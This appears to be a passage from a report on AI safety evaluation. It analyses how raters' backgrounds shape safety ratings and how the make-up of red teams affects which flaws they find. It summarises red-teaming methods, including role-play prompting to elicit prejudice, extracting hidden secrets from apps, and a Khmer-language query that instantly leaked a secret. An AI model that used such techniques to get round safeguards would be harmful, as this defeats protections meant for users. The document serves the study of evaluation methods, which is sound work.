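Other developers can hire the same specialist contractors as OpenAI, such as Irregular. If a contractor misconfigures its test environment or trains its staff on a flawed answer key, the same error can appear in the results of every developer that hires it. Someone comparing those results might mistake them for independent confirmation. The error would also not be evidence about the demographics of the contractor's staff, since people of any age or nationality would get the same wrong result from the same faulty set-up.

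## How much do safety ratings differ with the rater's background?

People of different ages, ethnic groups and countries rate safety somewhat differently on average, but the people within each group differ from one another much more. The mix of groups on a panel therefore affects its results, but an evaluator can infer only a limited amount about any one rater from that person's group.

### The DICES datasets

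The most detailed evidence comes from two datasets called DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), which Google researchers released in 2023 (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, *DICES Dataset*, 2023). The researchers drew both from a pool of about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into unsafe replies. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged only the chatbot's last reply.

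| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123, all in the US |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 104 after removals |
| Safety questions per conversation | 24 | 16 |
| Main comparison | Countries | Ethnic groups, ages and genders |

In DICES-990 each person rated only some of the conversations, while in DICES-350 everyone rated all of them. For DICES-350, the researchers wanted ten people for each of the 12 combinations of three age groups (Gen Z, millennials, and Gen X or older) and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and white). But the final 104 raters included only two white millennials, as well as 13 multiracial people, a group that wasn't in the plan. The published age counts conflict. Aroyo and colleagues report 49 raters from Gen Z and 27 from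 Gen X or older, whereas *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports 34 and 42 for the same 104 people.

Nineteen raters were removed from DICES-350 for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The counts before and after show that 14 of them were men, so the filter removed 23% of the men and 8% of the women. It removed no Latine raters. Men may have done more careless work, but the group comparisons describe only the raters who passed the checks.

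Raters answered yes (there is a problem), no or unsure to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. One yes made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". If there was no yes but at least one "unsure", the verdict was "unsure", and otherwise it was "safe". In DICES-350, just over 60% of verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

This rule magnifies small differences between raters. Suppose a rater wrongly answers yes to each question 2% of the time, independently of the other questions. With 16 questions she will call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe, and with 24 questions 38%. A rater who never makes this mistake will call none of them unsafe. Two raters can also call the same conversation unsafe for different reasons.

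In their first analysis of the 990 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues found that two American raters differed on about one of the 24 questions per conversation, and two Indian raters on about 2.3. Women disagreed with each other less than men did. But a few raters account for much of the Indian figure. Indian men from one of the two suppliers differed from each other on about 4.4 questions, and that supplier provided only 12 Indian raters, men and women combined.

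### Separating raters from conversations

The 104 raters and 350 conversations of DICES-350 yield 36,400 verdicts, but these are far from independent. One lenient person contributes 350 lenient verdicts, and one shocking conversation attracts 104 harsh ones. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) handle this with a *multilevel model*, which estimates a separate tendency for every rater and every conversation:

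score = α + rater + conversation + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise

Each x is 1 if the rater belongs to a given group and 0 otherwise, and its β is the difference associated with belonging to that group. The "rater" term is how much stricter or more lenient the rater is than expected from her background. A low score corresponds to "safe", a middle score to "unsure" and a high score to "unsafe". The model estimates the two cut-offs between these ratings from the data.

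Homan and colleagues fitted the model to both datasets together, a total of 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 verdicts. In one version, the effects of race, gender, age and education add up. In another, the effect of race can depend on gender, age, education and the round of data collection (two rounds for DICES-990, one for DICES-350).

Their main conclusions come from the second version. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. East Asian women called conversations unsafe less often than East Asian men did, while South Asian women did so more often than South Asian men. The evidence for the first combination is stronger, because the plausible range for the second includes no effect. Age had a clear effect, with younger raters more likely to say "unsafe". (One passage in the paper has this the other way round, but its table, its figure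 and its discussion all agree that younger raters were stricter.)

"No clear effect of race alone" is easy to misread because, in a model that includes combinations of factors, the figure for "South Asian" compares only South Asian men with degrees and white men with degrees, in one round of data collection. The simpler version, which compares whole groups, finds clear differences. In the table below, values above 1 mean a greater inclination to say "unsafe".

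| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian with white | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
| Indigenous with white | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| Latine with white | 1.28 | 0.89 to 1.86 |
| Black with white | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| East Asian with white | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Women with men | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 |

Homan and colleagues call these figures odds ratios. That term isn't strictly right for the probit model they used, but this doesn't affect which groups are stricter.

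South Asian raters' strictness may not be due to their ethnicity. More than half of the raters in the first two rounds lived in India, probably including most of the South Asian raters, and the model has no term for country. The strictness could therefore come from Indian norms, a local contractor's training or how these raters read the English questions. In the model, South Asian raters' chance of saying "unsafe" is 11% in the first round and 63% in the third, while white raters' chance rises only from 7% to 13%. Homan and colleagues suggest that South Asian raters may react more strongly to severe content, which was more common in the third round. But everyone in the third round lived in the United States, and only 21 of them were Asian of any kind, so the comparison is largely between different people in different countries.

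#### From 0.588 to 0.604

Without demographic information, the model explains 58.8% of the variation in verdicts, using only the tendencies of individual raters and conversations. Adding race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection raises this to 60.4%. This increase of 1.6 percentage points may understate how much background matters, because the tendencies of individual raters may already reflect their backgrounds.

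The small rise means that background adds almost nothing once the model has estimated how each person rates. It doesn't measure how much of the difference between raters is due to background. Suppose every woman in a pool were strict and every man lenient. A model that estimates each rater's tendency separately would capture this difference without data on gender. Adding gender would explain why the raters differ, but it would hardly change the total variation explained.

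The two percentages may not be based on the same verdicts, because 44 raters didn't give their race and the fit statistics suggest that the model with demographics left out their verdicts.

Another of Homan and colleagues' figures instead overstates the effect of background. Even without the tendencies of individual raters and conversations, the model with demographics explains 28.1% of the variation. But this includes the effect of the round, and the rounds differed in their conversations, countries and number of questions. Background alone must explain less, though the published figures don't show how much less.

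A better test is whether raters' personal tendencies vary less once the model accounts for their backgrounds. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this test for several safety datasets. Demographic variables improved the model's fit in all but two of them, even after a penalty for the extra variables, so the group differences are unlikely to be chance. But the variables reduced the variance between raters by only 5.25% on average, so almost 95% of the stable variation was among people with the same recorded demographics. Raters' cultural region also helped predict their ratings.

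### Agreement within and between groups

Two groups can be equally strict on average and still object to different conversations. The GRASP framework, which Prabhakaran and colleagues applied to DICES-350, looks for this by comparing agreement inside a group with agreement across its boundary. Their main measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Fleiss' kappa does:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

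An alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance. A related measure captures agreement between members of the group and outsiders. Dividing the alpha within the group by this measure gives the *group association index*. An index above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested each index against chance by shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters.

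No age group and neither gender had an index clearly different from 1. Several combinations of race and gender did:

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

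White men's index is the only one in the table that stays significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it rests on nine people. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute these men's cohesion to their preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". (For all raters the ratio was about two to one.)

Asian women agreed with raters outside their group more than with each other, which suggests that the label "Asian" combines people with different views. DICES-350 applies that label to both East Asian and South Asian raters. Homan and colleagues separated the two and found that the women in each group leaned in opposite directions, which may explain the result.

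The index is a ratio of two small numbers, so it can make differences look larger than they are. White men agreed with each other only modestly better than chance, and slightly less with everyone else. Which ethnic group appears most cohesive also depends on the measure. Latine raters were the most cohesive in DICES-350 by alpha, but Aroyo and colleagues found that white raters were the most cohesive by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

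The reason is that alpha discounts agreement more heavily when one answer dominates. Suppose two groups choose only between "safe" and "unsafe", and two random members of the same group agree 68% of the time. If the first group says "safe" 75% of the time, chance alone would produce 62.5% agreement, and its alpha is 0.15. If the second group splits its verdicts evenly, chance would produce 50%, and its alpha is 0.36. Raw agreement is more useful for judging whether a panel from one group would reach a unanimous verdict, while alpha is more useful for judging whether members pick out the same conversations.

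Age matters in Homan and colleagues' model but not in the GRASP results. The two analyses measure different things, and young raters can be stricter on average while still disagreeing among themselves about as much as they disagree with older raters. Homan and colleagues also had more than twice as many raters, including those in India.

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest using the highest index on each dimension to decide how to diversify a rater pool. For DICES-350, this would put race combined with gender first and age last. But race combined with gender has ten groups and age has three, and the highest of ten indices will tend to exceed the highest of three even if every difference is due to chance, particularly when the ten groups are small. An evaluator who follows the suggestion should repeat the test on new raters before they stop recruiting by age.

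### Other countries and other media

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions with at least 500 people in each. Together, participants rated the offensiveness of 4,554 English-language social media comments on a five-point scale. At least three people from each region rated each comment. Participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral values, including care, loyalty and purity, so the researchers could compare grouping people by region with grouping them by values.

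Ratings divided more consistently by region than by raters' values. The group association index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, but close to 1 for the Indian cultural sphere and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). Of six clusters of people with similar values, one had an index of 1.46, higher than any region, but the other five ranged from 0.75 to 1.05. Agreement was low even within regions. North Americans, for example, had an alpha of 0.14 with each other and 0.11 with everyone else.

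A regional average can also hide opposite patterns. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' analysis of the same data, the index was 1.00 for the Sinosphere as a whole, but 2.23 for its raters over 50 and 0.41 for those between 30 and 50.

D3CODE included only people who said they read and wrote English well, so it probably understates how much the regions' populations differ. Participants could also say that they didn't understand a comment, which those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. People in different regions may differ in how willing they are to admit confusion, since North Americans seem unlikely to have understood English comments less well. If so, some of the ratings from other regions are guesses.

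*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extends the DICES approach to text-to-image systems. Its dataset, DIVE, has many ratings for each of 1,000 prompts, from raters chosen to cover combinations of demographic traits. Researchers can use it to check whether group differences found in ratings of conversations also appear in ratings of images.

### Why background predicts individuals poorly

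In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues added demographic groups to a model that predicts how particular annotators will label a text. They ended up arguing against modelling annotators as representatives of their groups, since the ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from their group's average. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and another team fine-tuned large language models to make the same kind of prediction, and demographic labels were again a poor guide to an individual's ratings. A 2018 study by Joni Salminen and colleagues similarly found that the interpretation of online hate "varies by country, but more by individual".

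Raters' attitudes may predict their ratings better than demographics do. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people about their beliefs and demographics, then analysed how they rated the toxicity of social media posts. Raters' attitudes towards racism were related to how they judged racist language. This makes sense, because race is at best a rough indicator of someone's views on racism, and asking about those views is more direct. But D3CODE's mixed results for moral values show that not every measure of attitudes works better than demographics. *PluriHarms* has since collected harm ratings of AI prompts along with raters' demographics, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI, so attitudes and demographics can be compared there too.

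Homan and colleagues describe a 2021 study of 17,280 raters by Deepak Kumar and others, in which LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call a post toxic. But people who often saw others being targeted by toxic content were less likely to do so, perhaps because they had become used to it. Recruiting raters who have seen a lot of abuse may therefore not make the ratings stricter.

Estimates for small groups are unreliable even when a difference is real. Only ten people in the DICES pools identified as Indigenous, a category that includes Native Hawaiians, Alaska Natives and Indigenous Mexicans. Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous raters without higher education were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to call content unsafe, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so they could also have been slightly less likely. Having these ten people rate thousands more conversations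 would barely narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from which ten people were sampled.

### Small differences and large panels

These findings are compatible, because a group difference too small to predict one person's ratings can still shift a large panel's average rating. Suppose the 5.25% figure from *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* comes from two equally large groups, one stricter than the other. Their averages would then differ by about 0.47 within-group standard deviations. If raters typically differ from their group's average by 15 percentage points in how often they say "unsafe", the gap between the groups is about 7 points.

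Now draw a panel at random from each group and have both panels rate a long list of replies:

| Raters on each panel | Chance that the stricter group's panel is stricter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 25 | 95% |
| 100 | over 99.9% |

An evaluator who uses only group membership to guess which of two people is stricter will be wrong more than a third of the time. But if she hires 100 people from one group instead of the other, she can be almost certain whether her violation rate will rise or fall. If she is trying to measure the view of the whole population, this shift is the pool error *c* from the earlier model of scores.

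By the same calculation, a study would need about 70 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap. DICES-350 had between 13 and 25 raters in each ethnic group, and as few as four in some combinations of ethnicity and gender. It could easily miss a difference large enough to change an evaluation's result, and the differences that were statistically significant are likely to be overestimates. Adding raters to each group would improve the estimates more than adding conversations would.

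Recruiting a mix of groups protects the panel's average against such gaps, but the evaluator still can't predict what any one member will think. In DICES-350, 16 Black women agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with everyone else, so one Black woman on a panel can't represent the views of Black women in general.

### Which harms divide groups

How much a rater's background matters depends on the content. Sap and colleagues compared posts that attacked Black people, posts in African American English and posts that were merely vulgar. According to Homan and colleagues' summary, raters' demographics were related to how often they flagged the anti-Black posts, but less so to how they judged the other two kinds. A rater's race plausibly matters more when the content is about race than when it is merely vulgar.

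Davani and colleagues report that regions disagreed most about comments that mention a gender, sexual orientation or religion. They took each region's majority vote on a comment and calculated the standard deviation of the eight votes, which averaged 0.47 for these comments. It averaged 0.41 for a comparison set they had selected for being contentious, and 0.31 for comments with moral language. But with only about three raters per region, a majority vote is very uncertain. Eight coin tosses, scored as 0 or 1, have an average standard deviation of about 0.46, so the 0.47 could arise even if people in every region were evenly split about these comments. The group association indices are better evidence that regions differ, but they don't show which comments the regions differ on.

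Raters' backgrounds may also affect how strongly they respond to severity. Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters' chance of saying "unsafe" rises from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while white raters' chance rises by only 11 percentage points. This result again depends on the ten Indigenous raters.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns offence, bias and similar social harms. Among the DICES conversations that experts labelled by topic, about 22% were about race, 14% about politics and 10% about gender, but only 7% about medicine. D3CODE consists entirely of comments that people might find offensive. The same groups may differ by more or less when they judge instructions for a cyberattack or a dangerous drug combination.

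For those harms, the relevant background is more likely to be what a person has studied, worked at or lived through. The DICES survey asked about gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, age, education, native language and disability, but not about occupation. A panel with ten people in each of the 12 cells DICES planned could still include nobody who knows how ibuprofen affects someone taking lithium.

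## Does it matter who does the red-teaming?

The studies in the previous section compared how people with different backgrounds judge replies. Red-teamers also influence which replies there are to judge. Someone with a different background might look for different harms, be better or worse at getting a model to produce them, or be quicker to notice when an attack has worked. A team reports a flaw only if one of its members does all three:

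P(reports the flaw) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if she tries) × P(recognises the success)

Suppose a pharmacist on a red team has a 50% chance of asking about lithium and painkillers, while each of the other testers has a 1% chance. Anyone who asks gets a dangerous reply 40% of the time. The pharmacist recognises 90% of dangerous replies and the others recognise 30%. The pharmacist then has an 18% chance of reporting the flaw, 150 times the 0.12% chance for each of the others. But if an evaluator told everyone to ask about lithium and painkillers and counted the dangerous replies herself, she would find no difference between the pharmacist and the others.

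### Matching people to the group under attack

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested skill and recognition separately. In January 2024 they had 225 people attack a proprietary chatbot for Google DeepMind, and 286 people rate or arbitrate the results. Most of the 313 participants, all living in the United States, did both. The attackers produced 8,360 dialogues averaging about 16 turns.

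Software generated the instructions for each dialogue. They specified which rule the attacker should try to make the chatbot break, how aggressively to push, and which everyday use to imitate, such as looking up facts. The attacker chose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a race, a gender or a combination of the two to target.

Weidinger and colleagues planned for members of the targeted group to carry out half of these attacks and outsiders the other half. They normally had group members rate the dialogues, because they regard experience of being stereotyped as a form of expertise, but they also collected some outsiders' ratings for comparison. Medical professionals and fact-checkers rated the dialogues in their own fields.

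| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who saw a hate speech violation | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters who saw a stereotype violation | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Raters who saw a violation, both rules combined | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Attackers who broke the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attackers who broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The paper's text gives outsiders' combined rate as 30%, but its table gives 39%, the figure used above. The table's figure is more plausible, because outsiders' rate was 41% for each rule separately. Even 39% can't be quite right, since a combined rate can't be lower than both of its parts.

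In-group raters saw more hate speech violations than outsiders did. The three-point difference on stereotypes could easily be due to chance. In their written explanations, in-group raters more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something the user had said, and more often excused a reply because it contained a disclaimer.

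The nine-point gap mostly compares ratings of different dialogues, since only 17% of the dialogues in the comparison had ratings from both kinds of rater, so it isn't a clean measure of how two people would judge the same dialogue. The significance test also seems to treat all ratings as independent, although each rater gave dozens, so the true p-values are probably higher. In-group raters were stricter, but their verdicts are more accurate only if the ratings are meant to capture the view of the people harmed, or if in-group raters understand the written rule better.

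Attackers from the targeted group had no clear advantage. They broke the targeted rule slightly less often than outsiders, but broke at least one rule slightly more often. A modest advantage remains possible, since a p-value of 0.10 for a six-point lead implies a 95% interval from about −1 to 13 points. The instructions also told everyone which group to attack and which rule to break, so apart from choosing the topic, group members had no chance to come up with targets that outsiders might miss.

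#### Arbitration

Two raters judged each dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their answers. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person, the arbitrator, read the dialogue and both explanations before giving her own verdict and reasons. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three verdicts.

Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of simply taking a side. They often traced the disagreement to an unclear term, such as "promotes" in a dispute over whether a story about discrimination promotes it. A lone dissenter's argument is therefore considered, and the evaluator learns which words in the policy to clarify.

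Arbitration doesn't help when both raters miss the same danger, because they agree and no one reviews the case. It also skips dialogues that one rater thinks "probably" broke the rule and the other thinks "probably" didn't, because those verdicts are only one point apart, even though one means unsafe and the other safe. The arbitrator reads the raters' explanations before deciding, so her verdict isn't independent of theirs.

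### Why red teams cover different topics

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of STAR's dialogues with those from Anthropic's 2022 exercise, the public 2023 DEF CON event, and real conversations that users had flagged for bad chatbot behavior. They sampled up to 4,000 dialogues from each source, used software to sort them into 20 clusters by content, and named the clusters by hand. The table combines some of the clusters.

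| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, malicious acts, drugs and explosives | 45% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Hate, racism and gender bias | 15% | 7% | 51% | 6% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3% | 25% | under 1% | 3% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Mathematics | under 1% | 9% | under 1% | 2% |
| Advice, images and software | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 44% |

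The three groups had different tasks, so the differences between their attacks don't show that crowdworkers think of crime, hackers think of passwords, and a more diverse pool thinks of discrimination. STAR's instructions often told people to elicit hate speech or stereotypes, which probably explains why half of the dialogues are about them. At DEF CON, participants earned points for set challenges, which included extracting a hidden credit card number and getting a model to make a mistake in arithmetic, so anyone who wanted to win had a reason to try these, whatever their expertise.

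Anthropic's crowdworkers had the most freedom, since Anthropic asked them to make the AI behave badly without telling them how. But it paid them per task, which rewarded whatever worked quickly. STAR paid people for their time, so they had no reason to rush. The exercises also tested different models in different years, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference, if any, is due to the participants' identity.

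Feffer and colleagues kept the attacker the same and varied only the instructions. They took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, from a broad category such as physical harm to a single dangerous request. They used the resulting 45 versions for 22,500 attacks on five AI models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions specified the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. Instructions that included examples produced more successful attacks, and those that explicitly defined harm produced fewer.

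The attacker was an AI model, so human red-teamers may respond differently to the instructions. The effects of examples, definitions and length are also hard to separate because all the instructions derive from only five originals. Still, if one attacker's success rate depends on the instructions, an evaluator can't attribute a difference between two red teams' results to their members unless both teams had the same instructions.

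The bottom row of the table is a better candidate for a shared blind spot. Advice, images and software account for 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but for about 1% or less of each red team's dialogues. Part of the gap is probably harmless, because users may flag replies that are useless rather than dangerous, and STAR's attackers couldn't upload files. But three quite different groups all spent almost no time on the ordinary requests that most often went wrong for users. Red-teamers who are trying to make a chatbot misbehave may not think to test everyday requests, such as asking for a restaurant recommendation.

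### What people targeted by a stereotype bring

Experiments that let people choose their own attacks can show more about what they look for. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 people who had attended South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on graduates of these universities. Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot express this prejudice.

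The participants drew on their own lives. One worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in competitive neighbourhoods want tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to imagine such a parent interviewing a tutor from a regional university, then talking about the tutor to a friend. An outsider might not have thought of this scenario. However, Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, and they gave participants a card of suggested strategies. Of the 82 attacks, 37 used one particular suggestion from the card, which was to have the chatbot play a prejudiced character.

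Participants judged 52 of the 82 attacks successful. Those who were more sensitive to bias reported more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. But participants rated their own attacks, so the more sensitive ones may have been better at recognising prejudice rather than at eliciting it. Evaluators who want to compare attackers' skill should have the same raters judge every attack without knowing who wrote it.

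The participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20. Kim and colleagues had already excluded seven applicants who showed symptoms of trauma. This was responsible, but it may have kept out people who had suffered the worst discrimination and knew of attacks that nobody else would try. *Organization Matters* cites research showing that members of marginalized groups often do this kind of work as volunteers, and that it rarely helps their careers.

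### Red-teaming in other countries and languages

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a much broader test in late 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asian countries to test four models for cultural bias. They worked in English and in a language of their own region. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

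Before the challenge, the experts discussed a list of nine kinds of bias, based partly on a benchmark designed for the United States. The Indian participants ranked caste as their top concern, although it wasn't on the list. South Koreans added physical appearance. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young. This is good evidence that people from different places look for different harms, but IMDA had asked participants for examples from their own cultures, so some difference between countries was likely.

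Each country then voted for its three most important categories. None chose sexual orientation or disability, although Indonesian participants had described prejudice against gay people during the discussion. Neither category became one of the four named in the challenge, though participants could test other biases under a fifth heading for "unique" local concerns. When a group votes on what to test, it can leave out a harm that only a few members consider important, even if somebody has raised it.

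The results also depend on the scoring rules. At the in-person event, a successful attack earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two prompts and one point if it took three. IMDA wanted short attacks because they are easier to turn into a benchmark. Of the 1,335 attacks that annotators accepted, 86% needed only one prompt, and IMDA concludes that bias is easy to elicit. But under different rules, participants might have found more biases that emerge only in a long conversation.

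About 69% of the accepted attacks were in regional languages. IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, while acknowledging that participants' fluency played a part. But 69% is a share of the successful attacks, and if participants also made 69% of their attempts in regional languages, the success rates for English and regional-language attacks would be equal. The raters also differed, with IMDA's staff scoring the English attacks and a single annotator from each country scoring those in its own language. There were no other scores for those attacks to compare against, so an unusually strict or lenient annotator could go unnoticed.

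IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second event that largely avoided this problem. More than 80 people from 14 countries, including specialists in AI, cybersecurity and linguistics, tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. An attack counted if the participant obtained a secret piece of text, so success didn't depend on anyone's opinion about harm.

In one case, a participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to make an app reveal the secret in English. In Khmer, the same app revealed it immediately when asked whether it knew any special words. One example can't show how much weaker safeguards are in Khmer generally, but a red team without a Khmer speaker would probably have missed this flaw. Testers from many ethnic backgrounds would still have lacked the language skill if they spoke only English.

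Singapore has also run joint tests with other governments. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives* (2025) mentions one with Japan that covered ten languages. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to another, in which Singapore's and South Korea's AI safety institutes examined whether AI agents could do routine tasks without leaking data. A common procedure makes results from different countries easier to compare, but a harm it omits will go untested in every country, however varied the testers are.

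### Inheriting other people's attacks

Researchers often reuse published lists of attacks, so the choices of the people who wrote a list can affect evaluations run by others. Ten of the 22 computer scientists interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* said they reused existing datasets. They usually inherited the datasets' definitions of harm as well. One of them selected mostly prompts about illegal acts because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious.

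Others built their own datasets but still had to decide what to leave out. One interviewee's team collected examples of social stigmas, then kept those that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees focused on single-prompt attacks. None had red-teamed with experts from outside computer science, although one said that judging instructions for making poison gas required a professional.

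The interviewers attribute some of these choices to the interviewees' training. In their account, 20 interviewees saw red-teaming as a search through possible prompts, an approach familiar from reinforcement learning, and two saw it as detecting inappropriate content, a standard task in language processing. But 14 of the 22 described their expertise as language models or language processing, so a person's specialty within computer science doesn't seem to predict their approach well. The lack of contact with other disciplines probably matters more.

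Laboratories that take their attacks from the same dataset share its gaps, much as developers that hire the same contractor can share its errors. A dataset can also cover less than its size suggests. One interviewee found that a well-known dataset of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words.

### Can a diverse team beat an able one?

Advocates of diverse teams often cite a theorem published in 2004 by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page, usually summarised as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, a problem has many possible solutions, each with a value. A problem-solver starts from one solution and moves to better ones until she gets stuck. In a team, another member then carries on from there, and the team stops when nobody can improve the solution. A person's ability is the average value she reaches on her own across all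 starting points.

The theorem's main conditions are:

- Nobody ever moves to a worse solution.
- Nobody can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
- One type of problem-solver has higher ability than all the others.

Hong and Page prove that, if the pool is large enough, a randomly chosen team of a certain size will do better than a team of the same size with the pool's most able members.

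A small example shows why. Suppose there are four possible attacks on a chatbot, worth 1 to 4 according to how harmful a reply they get. A hacker and a nurse each try to improve on every attack:

| Starting attack | Hacker gets to | Nurse gets to | Both get to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

The hacker is more able than the nurse. But a second hacker who thinks exactly like the first would also get stuck at 3. A team of two hackers therefore averages 3.75, while the hacker and the nurse together always reach 4. The general proof works the same way. A very large pool contains many copies of the most able type, and they take all the places on the team chosen for ability. A large enough random team includes every type, so someone can always improve on the current solution until the team reaches the best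 one.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is nearly trivial, because it compares a team that has every type of problem-solver with a team of clones, and that it doesn't support general claims about the value of diversity. If the pool in the example also contained a hacker with some medical training, who gets from 1 or 3 to 4 but is stuck at 2, she would average 3.5. The two most able *different* people would then be the two hackers, and as a team they would also always reach 4, without the less able nurse.

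In Hong and Page's computer simulations, which did not rely on clones, ten randomly chosen problem-solvers did slightly better than the ten most able ones, who tended to use similar methods. But the problems were random, so success on one part of a problem did little to predict success on the next. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and others showed in 2019 that a team of the most able can do better than a random team when problems have more structure and skill carries over from one part to the next.

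Some of the theorem's conditions fit red-teaming. A tester can always discard a prompt that made the reply less harmful, and nobody finds the worst flaw from every starting point. Something close to the theorem's comparison with clones can also happen in hiring. If an evaluator ranks applicants by how many standard attacks they can carry out, the top ten may all have learned the same tricks, and the next person worth hiring might be well down the list.

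The relay is less realistic because many red-teamers work alone in separate chats. Nobody takes over where a colleague got stuck unless the evaluator has them share their attempts. The model also requires everyone to agree on which solution is better, but STAR's raters often disagreed even about whether a reply had broken a rule. If the hacker doesn't realise that a reply about lithium is dangerous, she may discard the nurse's best attack.

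The most doubtful condition is that somebody in the pool can always make progress, which assumes that the pool has no shared blind spots. If it has one, every team drawn from it may get stuck at the same point, whether the evaluator picks members at random or by ability. A red team also usually wants to find many flaws rather than the single worst one, so the earlier calculation of the share of flaws that nobody finds fits its task better than the theorem.

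### Expertise as well as demographics

The model depends on people getting stuck in different places. Demographic differences are one possible cause of that, and professional training is another. Kim and colleagues cite a study of healthcare AI in which medical professionals found serious clinical risks that technical testers had missed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends mixing people from different roles. It argues that technical teams are best placed to find weaknesses in a model, but that a red team should also ask whether the whole product could work against its users' interests.

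An evaluator should choose people according to the harm she is testing for. Raters from the targeted group seem especially useful for hate speech, native speakers for failures in a particular language, and clinicians for dangerous medical advice. These groups can overlap, but one can't substitute for another, since even five doctors from five ethnic groups may all be unaware of a slur.

Experts also need some freedom to use what they know. Weidinger and colleagues warn that detailed instructions like theirs may hinder experts, and suggest that experts treat them as a starting point. An evaluator could use generated instructions to cover the harms she already knows about, then let experts spend part of their time on whatever worries them. Under STAR's matching rules, medical professionals would have rated the lithium reply, but only after an attacker had thought to ask about lithium.

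## Do shared errors bias the results of safety evaluations?

A panel of raters judges the replies that red-teamers get from a chatbot, and its verdicts go into a violation rate, a ranking or the training data for the next model. An error that the raters share may cancel out, or it may change the result.

### One conversation, two panels

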